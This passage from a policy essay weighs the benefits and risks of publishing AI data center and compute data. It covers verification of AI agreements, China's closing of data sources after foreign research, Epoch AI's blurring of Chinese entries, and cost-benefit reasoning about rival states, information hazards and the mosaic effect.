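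Inspections can work if they are narrow enough. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were hard to track by satellite because they were small and mobile. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed closer inspection at one production site, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

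Iraq could not get such a compromise. It had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, but inspectors could not confirm this without access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed these visits to protect the regime, and that American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

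Satellite images avoid most of this problem, since a state will watch its rival from space with or without an agreement. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman adds that widely available images make the locations of bases common knowledge, so a state reveals less by letting inspectors visit them. Commercial images also let a government make a public accusation without revealing its own methods. Public lists of data centers could help an AI agreement in both ways. But Vaynman also warns that states can hide violations better once they know what satellites can see, and notes on how researchers confirmed a data center carry the same risk.

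AI compute is harder to hide than some weapons but easier to hide than warships. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every large AI training run in advance. Large data centers are visible and depend on a narrow supply of chips, which makes them easier to monitor than biological laboratories. But the same cluster may train a commercial model one month and run military software the next. An inspector who checked its chips, network and workload could therefore learn how fast the country can mobilize its compute and which sites its military relies on.

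Daley wants monitoring systems that report only whether a run complied, and that let the inspected side verify what data the systems collected. Chips that produce cryptographic records of their use might do this, much as the missile sensor did. Nobody has yet shown that such records would hold up against a determined government. Daley also points out that better analysis can make agreement harder, because software that finds violations in a set of records can also find secrets in it. An agreement also has to be in both sides' interest, and a country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.

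### What satellite images can verify

In its study of data center construction, the Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one part of checking future AI agreements. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs its own image analysts to help monitor civilian nuclear programs. How much such images would help depends on what the agreement limits:

| Possible limit | What images from space can show |
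|---|---|
| No construction at a named site | Whether work is under way, and roughly how far along it is |
| No undeclared large sites | Some of them, if other evidence suggests where to look |
| A cap on a site's power | A rough estimate, if the cooling equipment is visible |
| A cap on the number of chips | An indirect estimate that depends on the type of chip |
| A cap on the size of a training run | Almost nothing |

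Aerial and satellite images are best for checking limits on large outdoor equipment. At the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, local authorities had allowed 15 gas turbines. Aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025, and the owner began removing the extra ones after public complaints. A satellite image from October showed 12. Satellite images could also have revealed the excess, since the turbines were easy to count from above.

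Construction is also easy to follow by satellite, and images of the unfinished floor may show how many rows of computers the owner plans to install. Satellite images show much less once the building is complete. Smaller data centers can occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and clouds can block the view for long periods in some regions. SatVu's newest heat-sensing satellite, launched in March 2026, has a resolution of about 3.5 meters, which may help show whether a finished site is running.

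A limit on a site's power would need a wide margin for error. If an agreement capped a site at 100 MW of IT power and analysts using Epoch AI's method estimated 120 MW, they could not be confident that the owner had exceeded the cap. The study reached a similar conclusion about Colossus 1, which has a published capacity of 300 MW and which Epoch AI's method estimated at about 200 to 500 MW.

Even an exact figure for a site's power would not be enough to enforce a limit on its compute. The owner could more than double the site's compute by replacing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's more efficient GB200s, without using more power or adding cooling equipment.

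Training runs are harder still, because a building looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Suppose an agreement required states to declare any run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A site with 81,000 H100e, running at 40% of its peak speed, could finish such a run in:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (81,000 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days

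An inspector allowed in a month later would arrive after the owner had trained the model and possibly copied it elsewhere. To get warning in time, the other side would need records from the chips while they were running, which would bring back the tradeoff that satellites avoid.

The two governments would also have to agree on who examines the evidence. China's state-run Global Times dismissed the silo discoveries as part of an American plot, and Beijing could say the same of data center estimates from an American nonprofit. An international body with its own analysts might be more credible to both sides, but only if each trusted it to keep out the other's spies. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

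## How China closed sources after foreign researchers used them

Outside estimates of China's compute depend partly on documents that Chinese companies and officials post online and can later remove. If they remove documents because a foreign researcher published findings from them, democracies lose a source. China has closed several sources since 2022. Foreign research was probably one cause, but Beijing was also restricting data for reasons unrelated to compute.

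### Supercomputers and sanctions

The Top500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. Owners choose whether to submit their machine's score on a standard test of solving linear equations. According to Pilz and colleagues, announcements of new Chinese supercomputers in the late 2010s and early 2020s frequently led to US sanctions. The US government was worried about military use of the machines and put the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centers on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to them.

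China stopped submitting systems to the Top500 in 2022. Pilz and colleagues write that Chinese owners "presumably" wanted to avoid scrutiny and sanctions. This motive is an inference, but insideHPC, a trade publication, calls it the consensus theory. The publication dates the withdrawal to 2017, possibly because China's most powerful new machines were missing from the list before the smaller ones were. In October 2022 the United States introduced its first export controls on AI chips, which gave owners another reason to disclose little, especially if they had smuggled chips.

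A Chinese computing society still publishes a list of the country's top 100 supercomputers, but it leaves out the machines that would interest foreigners most. In the edition that insideHPC examined, the leading system had a peak performance of 620 petaFLOPS, enough for fifth place on the Top500 at the time. Experts widely believe that China has at least three machines above 1,000 petaFLOPS, but none was on the list.

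Foreign researchers could not have prevented this loss by withholding their reports, because American officials could read the owners' announcements themselves. The events of 2023 are a better test of whether such reports lead China to close sources.

### The databases that closed in 2023

In March 2023 universities and research institutes outside China learned that they would lose part of their access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main academic database. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* describes what closed over the next few months:

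- CNKI withheld dissertations, conference proceedings, the national census and statistical yearbooks from its foreign subscribers.
- Overseas users of Wind, a leading provider of financial data, reported losing access.
- Qichacha, a register of Chinese companies, began asking for a Chinese phone number.
- Tianyancha, another company register, stopped opening for anyone with an internet address outside mainland China.

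That May, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Beijing had acted partly because American think tank reports had alarmed senior officials (summarized in Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*). The reports came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), among others. One that caught Beijing's attention was CSET's "Silicon Twist", a June 2022 brief on how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips. "Silicon Twist" analyzed thousands of purchasing records and described steps the US government could take to cut off the supply, so a Chinese official who read it would have had an obvious reason to hide such records.

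But China already had new rules, in effect since September 2022, that require a government review of major data exports, and The China Project dates the start of the closures to these rules. A notice from the University of California, Berkeley to its library users also fits this explanation. It said the authorities had marked for review many kinds of content "previously viewed as mundane", and that access would return once Chinese publishers had met the review requirements.

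China also closed far more sources than it would have needed to close to hide military chip purchases, which do not appear in a census. In the same months, the authorities targeted the Chinese offices of foreign consultancies and widened the law against espionage. China has since made data unavailable to its own citizens too. *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) reports that officials have stopped publishing hundreds of statistics, including land sales, unemployment indicators and soy sauce production.

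Both explanations can be right. Schneider and Zhang (2023) quote a Wall Street Journal passage saying that the wider campaign was about controlling how people describe China, while the restrictions on foreign access to databases "began in earnest" after the think tank reports. Most likely, the reports affected when China closed these databases and which ones it chose, under rules that would have restricted some of them anyway.

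### Whether the think tanks should have held back

CSET called the loss of access "dismaying" but said it would not discourage its researchers. A spokeswoman told the Journal that CSET did not know what had prompted the restrictions. Scharre (2023), in *Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction*, promised that CNAS would continue "undaunted". He argued the following week, in the CNAS commentary *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), that the restrictions made both countries less safe because rivals need more information about each other as they become more hostile.

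CSET researchers developed this argument in an essay for Time. They wrote that if careful analysts lose their sources, policymakers will listen more to people who assume the worst or have little evidence. One of their examples is the American case for invading Iraq, which relied heavily on a report that Baghdad had acquired 100,000 aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. The threat turned out to be overstated. The researchers also warned Beijing that secrecy would put off investors and scientific partners.

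This is a good argument against closing the databases, and it fits the American overestimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s. It is a weaker answer to how much a think tank should publish. Even if "Silicon Twist" was accurate and balanced in every line, it could still have given Chinese officials a reason to hide the records, because it explained how to stop their military from getting chips.

Mark Witzke of the research firm Rhodium Group told The China Project that researchers should not hold back, since somebody will eventually use any data that is open. That is true of reading a document, but linking to it in a public report also shows the owner exactly which page to remove. An intelligence service, by contrast, can read a procurement website for years without the owner noticing. Researchers who leave out the link may therefore keep access to the source for longer, even if they publish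 the same finding.

The closures made research harder but did not stop it. Some researchers got around them by browsing through a Chinese internet address or buying the data from vendors on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Readers also found it harder to check earlier work, such as reports by a US congressional commission that had cited Qichacha. Researchers may also face personal risk, especially those with family in China. Victor Shih, who directs a China research center at the University of California San Diego, said that even using public information could count as a violation of the revised espionage law.

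### How Epoch AI blurred its Chinese entries

When Epoch AI released its dataset of GPU clusters in 2025, it published everything it had on systems outside China and Hong Kong. For Chinese systems, it removed the names and links and rounded the numbers to one significant figure. Epoch AI said it had read that coverage in American think tank reports had made China less open, so it wanted to protect its public sources and make owners less likely to delete relevant information. It said it might give some trusted researchers the full data on request.

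Pilz and colleagues also kept their method for finding Chinese systems out of their paper. Another reason for their caution was that some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost content or contained malware.

The effect is easiest to see with a machine whose details are public. The dataset's guide uses Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee, as its example. If Frontier were in China, the public entry would change as follows:

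| Field | Full entry | Blurred entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Oak Ridge NL Frontier | Hidden |
| AI chips | 37,632 | 40,000 |
| Compute | 7,283 H100e | 7,000 H100e |
| Power | 40 MW | 40 MW |
| Links to sources | Given | Removed |

Anyone who searches for the exact number of chips, "37,632", together with "supercomputer" will soon find the original document. A search for the rounded number, which could stand for anything from 35,000 to 45,000 chips, would turn up many unrelated pages.

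The blurred entry is still good enough for most analysis. Rounding to one significant figure never changes a number by more than a third, and the errors tend to cancel out when analysts add up many systems. Readers could still see that this machine has about 1/200 of the compute of Colossus 2.

Rounded numbers give away more in combination, which is a small case of the mosaic effect. Each of Frontier's chips is worth about 0.194 H100e. A reader who knew the type of chip could use the rounded compute figure, which stands for 6,500 to 7,500 H100e, to narrow down the number of chips:

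6,500 ÷ 0.194 ≈ 33,500 chips

7,500 ÷ 0.194 ≈ 38,700 chips

The rounded chip count rules out anything below 35,000, so the true number must be between 35,000 and 38,700. This narrows the range from 10,000 chips to fewer than 4,000. Hiding the chip type prevents this narrowing. The type is missing for about 40% of the systems in the dataset, although that is partly because Chinese announcements often leave it out.

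Blurring prevents honest readers from checking a Chinese entry or seeing which company owns the machine. It also may not keep sources open, because it only protects them from being identified. If the rounded totals persuaded Washington to tighten export controls, Chinese owners would have the same reason to disclose less as they had after the supercomputer sanctions.

### How much outsiders could still find

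Pilz and colleagues compared the Chinese compute in their dataset with national totals from the market research firm IDC to see whether Chinese secrecy had reduced their coverage. Their dataset covered 14% of the total in 2020, 12% in 2021, 13% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. The number of Chinese systems they added for each year fell in 2021 and 2022 but rose in 2024. They concluded that secrecy had only a limited effect on their coverage.

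The figures are reassuring, but they can't show what the researchers would have found if China had kept its sources open. A few large systems can also change the figures a lot. The Chinese compute in the dataset grew 3.5-fold in 2024, twice as fast as IDC's total, and a handful of big announcements could explain that jump. The dataset's main sources overall were company announcements, the Top500 and Epoch AI's own list of AI models, none of which closed in 2023. It is unclear how much the Chinese entries depended on the databases that did close, because the method is private.

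Coverage also doesn't measure how detailed the data is. Chinese announcements often omit the number of chips or the arithmetic precision, and some give one total for several campuses. The dataset accounted for about 3% of the advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance was thought to own, and none of Tencent's.

Research on sensitive subjects continued after the closures. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, identified more than 750 exaFLOPS (750,000 petaFLOPS) of existing and planned compute in China. It also found that at least 88 of the 856 organizations involved in the build-out had ties to the Chinese military, the defense industry or organizations under US sanctions. Similar findings had reportedly alarmed Beijing before the closures.

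China still publishes national totals, but they are hard to interpret without data on individual sites. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites 788 exaFLOPS for June 2025, from a Chinese industry conference, and an IDC forecast of 1,037 for the end of that year. The National Data Administration then counted 1,590. China may have built much faster than IDC expected, or the officials may have counted different machines.

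Even the US government may not have a good estimate of China's compute. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that Washington secretly has a credible estimate, and offers its own calculation in case it does not.

### Naming Chinese sites in 2026

By the summer of 2026, Epoch AI was publishing the names of Chinese data centers in its hub. The most detailed example is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, on which Epoch AI released a report on November 6. According to the site's hub entry, land clearing began in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, with 42 MW of IT power and 19,000 H100e. Two more buildings had brought the site to 170 MW and 81,000 H100e by August 2026.

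Under the old policy, readers would have seen 80,000 H100e at an unnamed site. Rounding would have hidden almost nothing about its size, since Cottier and Bye are 90% confident only that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100e. The main change is that Epoch AI now publishes the site's name, region, dates and evidence.

The most likely reason is that the hub relies on a different kind of source. It uses satellite images that Epoch AI buys from suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus, and a company can't remove its data center from those images as it could delete a web page. The older dataset, which Epoch AI no longer recommends, came mostly from web pages, and Epoch AI still keeps its full Chinese data private.

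The Horinger estimate still depends on some information that China controls:

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Could China withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction dates | Commercial satellite images | No |
| Cooling capacity | Commercial satellite images | No, though new buildings could hide the equipment |
| Share of server racks in use | A reported figure for the development zone | Yes |
| Completion of the fourth building | A local government announcement | Yes |
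| Speed of each chip | Huawei's disclosures | Only for future chips |
| Type of chip in each building | Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales | Partly, by releasing less about sales and production |

The share of racks in use, about 76%, matters more than it might seem. From the cooling equipment, Cottier and Bye estimate that the four finished AI buildings could support 286 MW. Epoch AI's entry projects only 216 MW once all four are running, which is about what 286 MW comes to after multiplying by 76%. If the figure had never been public and Epoch AI had assumed full racks, its current estimate would be:

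81,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 107,000 H100e

That is a third higher, but still well inside the range that Cottier and Bye give.

Losing track of the chips would do more damage. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, an entry on a site in Hebei province, shows how much can be learned from satellite images with little help from Chinese documents. Epoch AI dated the stages of construction from the cooling units and the substation. In December 2025, snow lay in some of the fan openings, which suggested that those units were off, because warm air would have melted it. Epoch AI estimated 169 MW from the cooling equipment, almost the same as at Horinger.

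But Epoch AI lists the Alibaba site at only 32,000 H100e because it assumes the chips are Nvidia's H20, a slower model made for the Chinese market. If they were the Huawei chips used at Horinger, the same power would support about 80,000 H100e. Overhead images cannot show which chips the site uses. Beijing could therefore hide more by restricting information about chip sales than by deleting construction notices. Doing so would hurt Huawei, which publishes its chip roadmap partly to attract customers.

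Ownership is also hard to determine from satellite images. Epoch AI listed the data center company VNET as the owner of the chips at the Inner Mongolian site until October 30, and now tentatively links the site to ByteDance, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

Satellite images have so far made up for closed sources at only a few large sites. The Huawei, Alibaba and VNET sites together have about 236,000 H100e. That would be 12% to 15% of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what China has now. To find and measure smaller sites, researchers still depend on documents that Chinese owners can remove.

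Epoch AI has been less careful with the remaining documents than it was in 2025. Its Horinger entry quotes the local announcement about the fourth building closely enough that an official could find the page.

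## Whether openness helps democracies more than their rivals

A publisher can answer the worry about rival governments by pointing out that the strongest of them have other ways to find out. Set out in full, this asymmetry argument runs as follows:

1. Strong authoritarian states have satellites, spies and analysts, so they can find and measure large data centers themselves.
2. Voters, legislators, journalists and the smaller allies of the democracies mostly cannot.
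3. A publication helps readers only by telling them something they could not otherwise have learned, or not as soon or as cheaply.
4. Strong states could do less harm with the little they learn than everyone else could do good with the larger amount they learn.
5. Publication therefore helps democracies more than their rivals.

The argument's first two premises are mostly right. Its fourth may be true of some facts about a site but not others, and the argument doesn't cover weak hostile states.

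### What strong states and democratic publics already know

Large data centers are "costly to conceal", according to Brookings, and China has both satellites and hackers, but it may not have examined the sites it can observe or understood what it found. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies improve their work on foreign AI development and find ways to monitor compute without other countries' cooperation. If the United States still has such gaps in its intelligence, China probably has some too.

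A strong state can also gain from a publication even if its spies could have found most of what it contains. The state can give a public document to all of its engineers, but it has to keep its spies' findings within a small circle. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings of Japan, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy ought to know about something so important, and that the Soviet Union could probably get most of the information anyway. This was the asymmetry argument, and the Soviet Union did have spies in the American program. The Soviet project still used the report as a guide to separating isotopes and a checklist of problems to solve, and thousands of engineers new to the subject used it as a textbook.

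Compute estimates are much less useful in this way, because nobody learns to build a data center from a table of H100 equivalents. Still, a ministry can share a published estimate with its planners and companies more easily than a secret one.

The second premise holds for some governments as well as for voters. According to IAPS, most AI companies do not have to report security incidents, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

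Withholding images can hurt the public more than it hurts analysts, as a case in South Korea shows. Google recently began blurring military sites there on Google Earth, including in old images that go back to 1985. Analysts can easily get around this with recent high-resolution images from the American companies Planet Labs and Vantor, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Now You Don't* (2026), but people who rely on free maps cannot. In March, news reports said that the United States was moving parts of a missile defense system from South Korea to the Middle East. In April, an American general told the Senate that no such system had moved. Other reports said that the launchers had moved to another South Korean base and come back, leaving only their interceptor missiles there for shipment. The blurring makes it harder for journalists and the public to work out which account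 is true.

Well-equipped readers lost almost nothing, but South Korea's main concern is presumably North Korea, which has far worse satellites than China and cannot openly buy images from American companies. The case supports the asymmetry argument where strong rivals are concerned, but it doesn't show how much weaker ones gain from openness.

### Who has made the argument about compute data

No publisher of compute data appears to have set out the asymmetry argument in full. When Epoch AI launched its hub, it said it wanted to help "the public, researchers, policymakers, and investors" understand the building boom. Its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain, speaking to 404 Media, contrasted industry insiders with everyone else, which covers only the argument's second premise. An Epoch AI researcher came closer in an online discussion of the institute's work on AI scaling, with an argument that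 had the same structure but concerned companies rather than rival states. The researcher argued that publication was unlikely to make big companies invest much more, since they already had huge incentives, while people worried about AI would benefit from good estimates.

Quirk (2026), in *Everything Routes Through a Data Center*, argues that requiring permission to use his data never stopped anyone willing to ignore the rule. He compiled a list of 18,110 data centers of all kinds from public websites and at first required users to ask before using it. A ratings agency and a satellite company were among those who asked, and he always agreed. He concluded, "It only taxed the people who were going to credit me anyway," and has since dropped the rule. This is a fair point about an unenforced license, but it doesn't show that a real barrier would fail.

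In *publishing alignment research and infohazards*, an online discussion about AI safety research, a commenter doubts that any vetting could keep out a determined government, and argues that restricted sharing would therefore mainly inform "the most intelligent, capable, and dangerous agents and organizations". The commenter still favors caution. The comment is also about research ideas, which a spy can use anywhere, rather than data on compute.

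The opposite claim, that compute data helps rivals more than democracies, is just as hard to find stated directly. Brookings expects adversaries to take more interest in data centers, but it is discussing where to build them. The US government acted on a similar view when it sanctioned MizarVision for publishing images of American bases, though an enemy gains different things from locating a base than from locating a data center.

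### Which readers gain enough to do harm

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when published AI research helps people misuse the technology more than it helps others prevent misuse. Two of their tests are whether a reader would have had the knowledge anyway (counterfactual possession) and whether the reader can use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to get it by themselves.

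A serious problem with the asymmetry argument is that it considers only the most capable states. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication by those states alone. In early 2026, Iran was closer than China to the "Goldilocks zone" of states that can act on published information but would struggle to gather it themselves. It had drones that could reach data centers in the Gulf but only one good imaging satellite.

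In software security, publishing a flaw often helps the defenders because a company can write a fix and send it to every user. Data centers are harder to defend. The owner can't move one after a map appears, and even a new fence or air defense system takes time and money. Most readers in democracies also don't use compute data for defense. A voter who learns how large a site is may be able to ask better questions about it, but this doesn't make the site safer. The benefits and harms of compute data therefore differ in kind and mostly fall on different people.

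Publishing data on AI compute could help an adversary even if all of it was already public, for a reason Bostrom (2011) explains in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. One type is the data hazard, in which the details themselves are dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. Another is the attention hazard, in which a publication adds no new facts but draws attention to the ones that matter most. An adversary has many ways to do harm and must search for the best, so a short list saves effort even when every item on it is public.

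A table of data centers ranked by compute fits this description fairly well. Readers may be able to find each site in the news, but they can use the ranking to decide where to start. A data center's floor plan would be closer to a data hazard.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. For example, blurring only the important sites on a map reveals which sites are important. His paper catalogues the harms of information, and he says he does not weigh them against the benefits, so a publisher can't decide what to do from the paper alone.

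### A worked example

The comparison can be written as a simple account:

Net value = benefit to democratic users − sum over rival states of (uplift × harm enabled)

Here counterfactual uplift runs from 0, if the rival would have had the fact anyway, to 1, if the rival could never have got it otherwise. The harm is the damage the rival could be expected to do with the fact, beyond what it would do without it.

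This example concerns one large data center and two facts about it, its total capacity and its detailed layout. Rival A has its own satellites. Rival B has no satellites but has weapons that can reach the site. The numbers below are invented, and the points are an arbitrary unit.

| Fact published | Benefit | Rival A: uplift × harm | Rival B: uplift × harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 10 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | +5 |
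| Detailed layout | 2 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | −16 |

Publishing a data center's layout has little benefit because voters and legislators rarely need it. Other researchers need the layout only if they want to check how someone estimated the data center's capacity.

Based on these numbers, a publisher should release the capacity and withhold the layout. Rival B causes most of the expected harm in both rows, although Rival A could do twice as much with either fact. Someone who followed the asymmetry argument and counted only Rival A would put the capacity at +9 and the layout at −1. The layout's score would then be so close to zero that a small change in the guesses could justify publishing it.

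The result for capacity is easy to reverse. If a war made Rival B more likely to attack and raised the harm from 10 to more than 22.5, the net value would fall below zero:

10 − 1 − (0.4 × 22.5) = 0

More rivals would also make the total negative. With three states like Rival B, it would be 10 − 1 − 12 = −3. The total would also be negative if Rival A's satellites helped it less than everyone assumed and its uplift was above 0.3 instead of 0.05.

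The result for the layout is much less sensitive to the estimates. Even if both rivals' uplift fell to 0.02 because nearly everyone who wanted the layout already had it, the net value would be only 2 − 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.2. A publisher who is unsure of the numbers can be fairly confident in the decision on the layout but should keep reviewing the one on capacity, especially when a conflict starts.

Real publishers don't have these numbers. Even if they did, a harm of 20 points could be a near-certain nuisance or a 1% chance of a disaster worth 2,000 points, and many people would not treat the two as equal. The benefit should include only what democratic users could not have learned elsewhere.

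### Weak states with strong friends

A state without good satellites can ask a partner for images, as Iran reportedly did. With such help, Rival B's uplift from learning a site's capacity might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, which would raise the net value of publishing the capacity to +8. If its uplift from learning the layout also fell to 0.1, publishing the layout would still have a net value of −4.

Restrictions on other sources may not hold for long either. American restrictions on commercial images during the 2026 war did not stop Iran from publishing its own satellite evidence online, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

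But a partner may refuse, delay or ask for something in return, while a free database is always available. Images alone also may not show what a building is for. Crowe (2026), in *Online Maps Reveal Sensitive Information on U.S. Military Bases*, quotes an investigation by the open-source research group Bellingcat, which found dozens of labels on Google Maps and similar services showing what buildings on American bases in the Middle East were for. Crowe points out that both the labels and any blurring of the images matter. Even a government that had Russian images could have learned something from the labels.

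For data centers, the equivalent of a label is the name of the company using the site or an estimate of how many chips are inside. A weak state with a generous partner would still gain something from this information, though less than it would without the partner. A publisher worried about such states should think more carefully about releasing names and rankings than about releasing images that show the roof.

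### The mosaic effect

Fitness apps provide a well-known example of the mosaic effect. One soldier's running route reveals little, but in 2018 the combined routes of many users revealed the outlines of military bases and the locations of American troops. Task & Purpose (2026) reports that hundreds of service members in the Middle East were still sharing such data eight years later, despite the military's efforts to stop them.

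Epoch AI compared six sources on the power of the Stargate site in Abilene. A reader with only one of those sources would not have known how much to trust it.

This matters for the account because the harm from one fact depends on what else is public. Suppose another publisher has already released the layouts of many data centers. Rival B can use a layout only if it knows which site is worth attacking, and a capacity figure would tell it. If that raised the harm from publishing the capacity from 10 to 25, the net value would be:

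10 − 1 − (0.4 × 25) = −1

The capacity figure hasn't changed, but publishing it has become harmful. Publishers who each consider only their own data can therefore all decide reasonably and still produce a dangerous collection together. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what the whole field should decide, which is a better question here than whether one more fact makes a difference.

Taken too far, though, the mosaic effect could justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might be combined with another. Combining facts is also what makes the data useful for oversight, as when a journalist compares a permit with a satellite image to check a company's claim. The objection deserves weight when someone can describe the other facts and how a rival would use them together, as in the example of the layouts, but not when it is only a general warning that adversaries might combine facts.

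### Open countries leave more records

Democracies tend to publish permits, court files and company accounts, so a database built from public records will describe their data centers in more detail than those of a closed state. Epoch AI acknowledges that its hub covers mostly American sites and that permit rules vary around the world. If rivals can learn about democracies' data centers but democracies can't learn about theirs, releasing the data might harm democracies on balance, even if it helps rivals only a little.

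Some of the imbalance would remain even in a perfect database, which would be mostly American because the United States has most of the world's AI chips. Quirk's list, which covers data centers of every kind, has 8,818 sites in the United States, 48.7% of the total.

Epoch AI also tries to correct the imbalance. It includes foreign sites that would be too small to qualify if they were American, and it uses satellite images where there are no permits. Its November 2026 report on Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, on its *AI data centers* page, shows that this can work for a large site in a closed country. But coverage of China is still thin, and smaller sites there are especially hard to measure.

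The imbalance is greatest for plans. An American permit can show how many buildings an owner intends to add before construction starts, which satellite images cannot show. For a Chinese site, outsiders often have to wait until construction starts. But a Chinese analyst can already read the American permit on the county's website, so Epoch AI's hub saves the analyst work without revealing anything secret. Closing the hub would not remove the imbalance, because the imbalance comes from the permits themselves, which residents need for decisions about their own towns.

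Democracies would also lose what they learn about China from the hub. The American government may have better sources, but smaller allies, legislators and academics mostly don't, and the second premise is about them. The hub gives them a lopsided picture of the world, but without it they would have almost none.

### Cheap compilation by AI agents

Software has made this kind of database much less work to build. Epoch AI often uses AI tools to find permits and search local governments' databases for a particular site, though its staff still do some of the work by hand. Working alone, Quirk built a list of 18,110 sites, using ordinary software to collect names and addresses from five sources. Cleaning the records took longer than everything else combined, and AI agents are well suited to much of that work.

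A rival government can run the same agents, so it gets less uplift from a published database, since it could soon have made something similar. Withholding the database is therefore less valuable. Publishing it also brings less benefit, because a journalist could use an agent too. If the benefit and both rivals' uplift fell by half in the worked example, both results would halve, to +2.5 for the capacity and −8 for the layout. The publisher should still release the capacity and withhold the layout, but each decision would matter less.

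A government that wants to know where its rival's data centers are will give the task to an AI agent and pay for satellite images to check the result, but most residents and local officials won't. Cheap agents should therefore reduce what hostile states gain from published data faster than they reduce what the public gains, which slightly strengthens the case for publishing data center capacity.

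This effect is limited because high-resolution images still cost money and somebody has to judge whether the answer is right. In Quirk's list, about 6,100 entries have coordinates only for a city, and others are placed in the middle of a state or a whole country. Quirk warns that anyone who points at a dot and names a building is "very likely wrong". An agent that copied such a list would produce a convincing map with many sites in the wrong place. A good publisher adds careful checking, which helps hostile readers as well as honest ones.

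The spread of AI agents also strengthens the mosaic effect, because connecting thousands of minor records no longer takes much patience. Each permit that a county clerk posts in effect adds to a national database, even if nobody has published one yet.

### When elected governments are the danger

Users in democracies don't all want the same thing from open data. An elected government may want secrecy for its own protection, or may misuse what it knows. IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage* reports on a BBC Verify analysis of satellite images, which showed that Iran had hit at least 20 American military facilities. The damage was much wider than the United States had publicly acknowledged, and Washington had meanwhile moved to block satellite images. Since Iran already knew roughly what it had fired at, the people who learned most from the images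 were probably voters in the United States and its allies.

A government could also misuse compute itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that senior officials could gain exclusive access to very capable AI and use it to build enough power to stage a coup. It recommends overseeing leading AI projects more closely and sharing their systems with several groups, so that no single person controls them.

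Misuse by an elected government counts among the possible harms of publishing compute data. Publication would give the US government some information it lacks, since it never finished its rule to collect chip data from companies. An administration could in theory use a public database to decide which company to pressure. But a government can demand records from companies on its own territory, which outsiders can't, so it needs the database less than its critics do. Publication is therefore more likely to restrain an elected government than to strengthen it. The data can show that a government or company has gathered an unusual amount of compute, but not what anyone is doing with it.

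### Telling everyone almost everything

The strongest case for openness comes from a 2026 proposal called "total research transparency". It applies to a scenario in which the United States and China have agreed to regulate AI development and check on each other. Nearly all AI research at leading projects would then be public, including code and experimental results. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside the data centers, and a strict limit on outgoing data would make the weights hard to smuggle out.

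Unlike the asymmetry argument, the proposal does not assume that rivals would learn little. Its authors give rough guesses of how much progress in AI algorithms would leak to secret projects under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|
| Almost all research public | 67% |
| Auditors inside, partly redacted reports outside | 47% |
| Researchers and auditors confined to the site | 14% |

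They accept the highest figure because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. When research is secret, the only experts with current knowledge work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Publishing the research would let academics and competitors look for mistakes. It would also make cheating harder, because a company might hope to outwit a few overworked auditors but could not predict what thousands of outsiders might check.

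The guesses also show why counterfactual uplift matters, since how harmful openness looks depends on how well secrecy would otherwise have worked. Moving from redacted reports to full publication adds 20 percentage points, not 67, because researchers who went home each evening would take many of the ideas with them. Compared with confining everyone to the site, full publication adds 53 points.

The paper concedes that if companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety research that could embarrass them. It also expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

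Much of this reasoning also applies to compute data. Officials who rely on a company's own figures for its chips have the same problem as officials who rely on its safety experts, and outside estimates give them something to check those figures against. But the proposal concerns research secrets more than buildings. If a rival learns an algorithm and copies it, the company may lose its lead but nothing is destroyed, whereas a hostile state that learns a data center's location and layout may be able to damage it.

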